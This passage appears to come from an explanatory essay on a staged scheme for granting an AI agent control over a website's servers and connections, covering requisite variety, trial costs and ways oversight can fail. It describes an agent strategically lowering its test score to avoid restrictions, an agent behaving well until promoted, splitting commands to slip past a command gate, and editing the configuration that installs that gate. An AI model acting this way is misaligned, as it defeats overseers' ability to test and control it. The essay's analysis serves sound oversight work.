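Suppose traffic has six levels, which need 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 servers. With 40 connections per server, the agent can safely run at most 13 servers, so it has only four useful responses. It can't serve visitors well at the two highest levels, however capable it is. Controlling both servers and connections gives it the missing responses. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies the law to AI agents in general and concludes that capability depends on the range of situations an agent can cover as well as on computing power.

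The scheme's speed limits can also keep an agent from responding to a disturbance in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a controller must match both the size and the frequency of disturbances. An agent that can add only one server every ten minutes can't respond to a surge that lasts five.

The law is a good argument against a permanent cap on the number of variables, but it doesn't show that the agent needs to control all of them. One setting with many values can provide more responses than several on-off switches, and a person can handle rare peaks, or visitors can queue. The law also applies to the people supervising the agent, so giving the agent more responses makes it harder to supervise. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites an argument that a one-off audit can't match the variety of what a fleet of agents may do.

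### Are the trials worth the cost?

The website agent needs 2,100 clean runs to reach stage 4. At $2 a run on a copy of the website, these cost $4,200, including $1,200 for stage 3. If joint control of servers and connections would save the company less than $1,200, the agent should stay at stage 2.

Trials that need human approval are slower. Taneja and Weber estimate that an agent at their 5% limit for shell commands would go through roughly 143 skill installations before it could run them unattended. They concede that for rarer actions, their method mostly identifies what nobody can responsibly automate. Such estimates assume an agent exactly at the limit, so one that fails less often would get through faster. The website's 1% standard requires 300 clean runs in a row, which an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would reach after about 350 runs on average.

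A new version of the model would in principle restart the whole process. The company could instead repeat only the last 300 runs, with all four settings, and return to the earlier stages if any fail. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage networks, replays the same faults under different conditions, which makes differences easier to detect. The company could likewise replay identical traffic for the old and new versions.

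### Could developers relabel variables to pass?

A developer could merge the servers and connections into a single setting called "capacity" and claim that the agent controls only one variable. The claim is true only if the software restricts the new setting to fixed combinations, such as 10 servers with 40 connections or 15 with 34. If the setting accepts any two numbers, the agent still controls two variables.

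Splitting an action into separate commands can also hide it. Taneja and Weber's gate detects a single command that downloads and runs a program. It missed all three test cases in which separate commands downloaded, enabled and ran the program, because it examines one command at a time.

Developers might also train an agent to pass the tests without noticing coupling. To show how this could happen, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the benchmark. The rule agreed with human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. Matched pairs would help expose the same problem in the staged scheme. Testers could give the agent the same job on two websites, one with a shared database and one with a separate database for each server. An agent that understands the coupling would move to 12 servers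 with 50 connections only on the second website.

### Good test results and bad aims

An agent may coordinate its settings perfectly in pursuit of something its owner doesn't want. Test results can even depend on those aims. Tian models an agent that values being deployed and knows that a high test score will lead to tighter restrictions. Its best test performance is

a = η − δBων, or zero if that is negative

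Here η is the agent's true capability, B is how much it values deployment, δ is how much it cares about the future, ω is the chance that the designer uses the score, and ν is how strongly a high score counts against deployment. If η is 10 and δBν is 4, the agent scores 10 when the designer never uses the score, 8 when the designer uses it half the time, and 6 when the designer always does.

The staged scheme rewards good results with more control, so an agent that wanted more control would have a reason to behave well until it was promoted. Tian's model assumes such motives and doesn't show that any real agent has them, but 300 clean runs wouldn't rule them out.

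Caps, locks and approval requirements work whatever an agent's aims are, as long as the agent can't change them. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their gate lacks this protection, because an agent with command-line access could edit the configuration that installs it. The program that enforces the website's limits should therefore run somewhere the agent has no permissions. If deliberate misuse of a permission would be disastrous, no number of clean runs should be enough to earn it.
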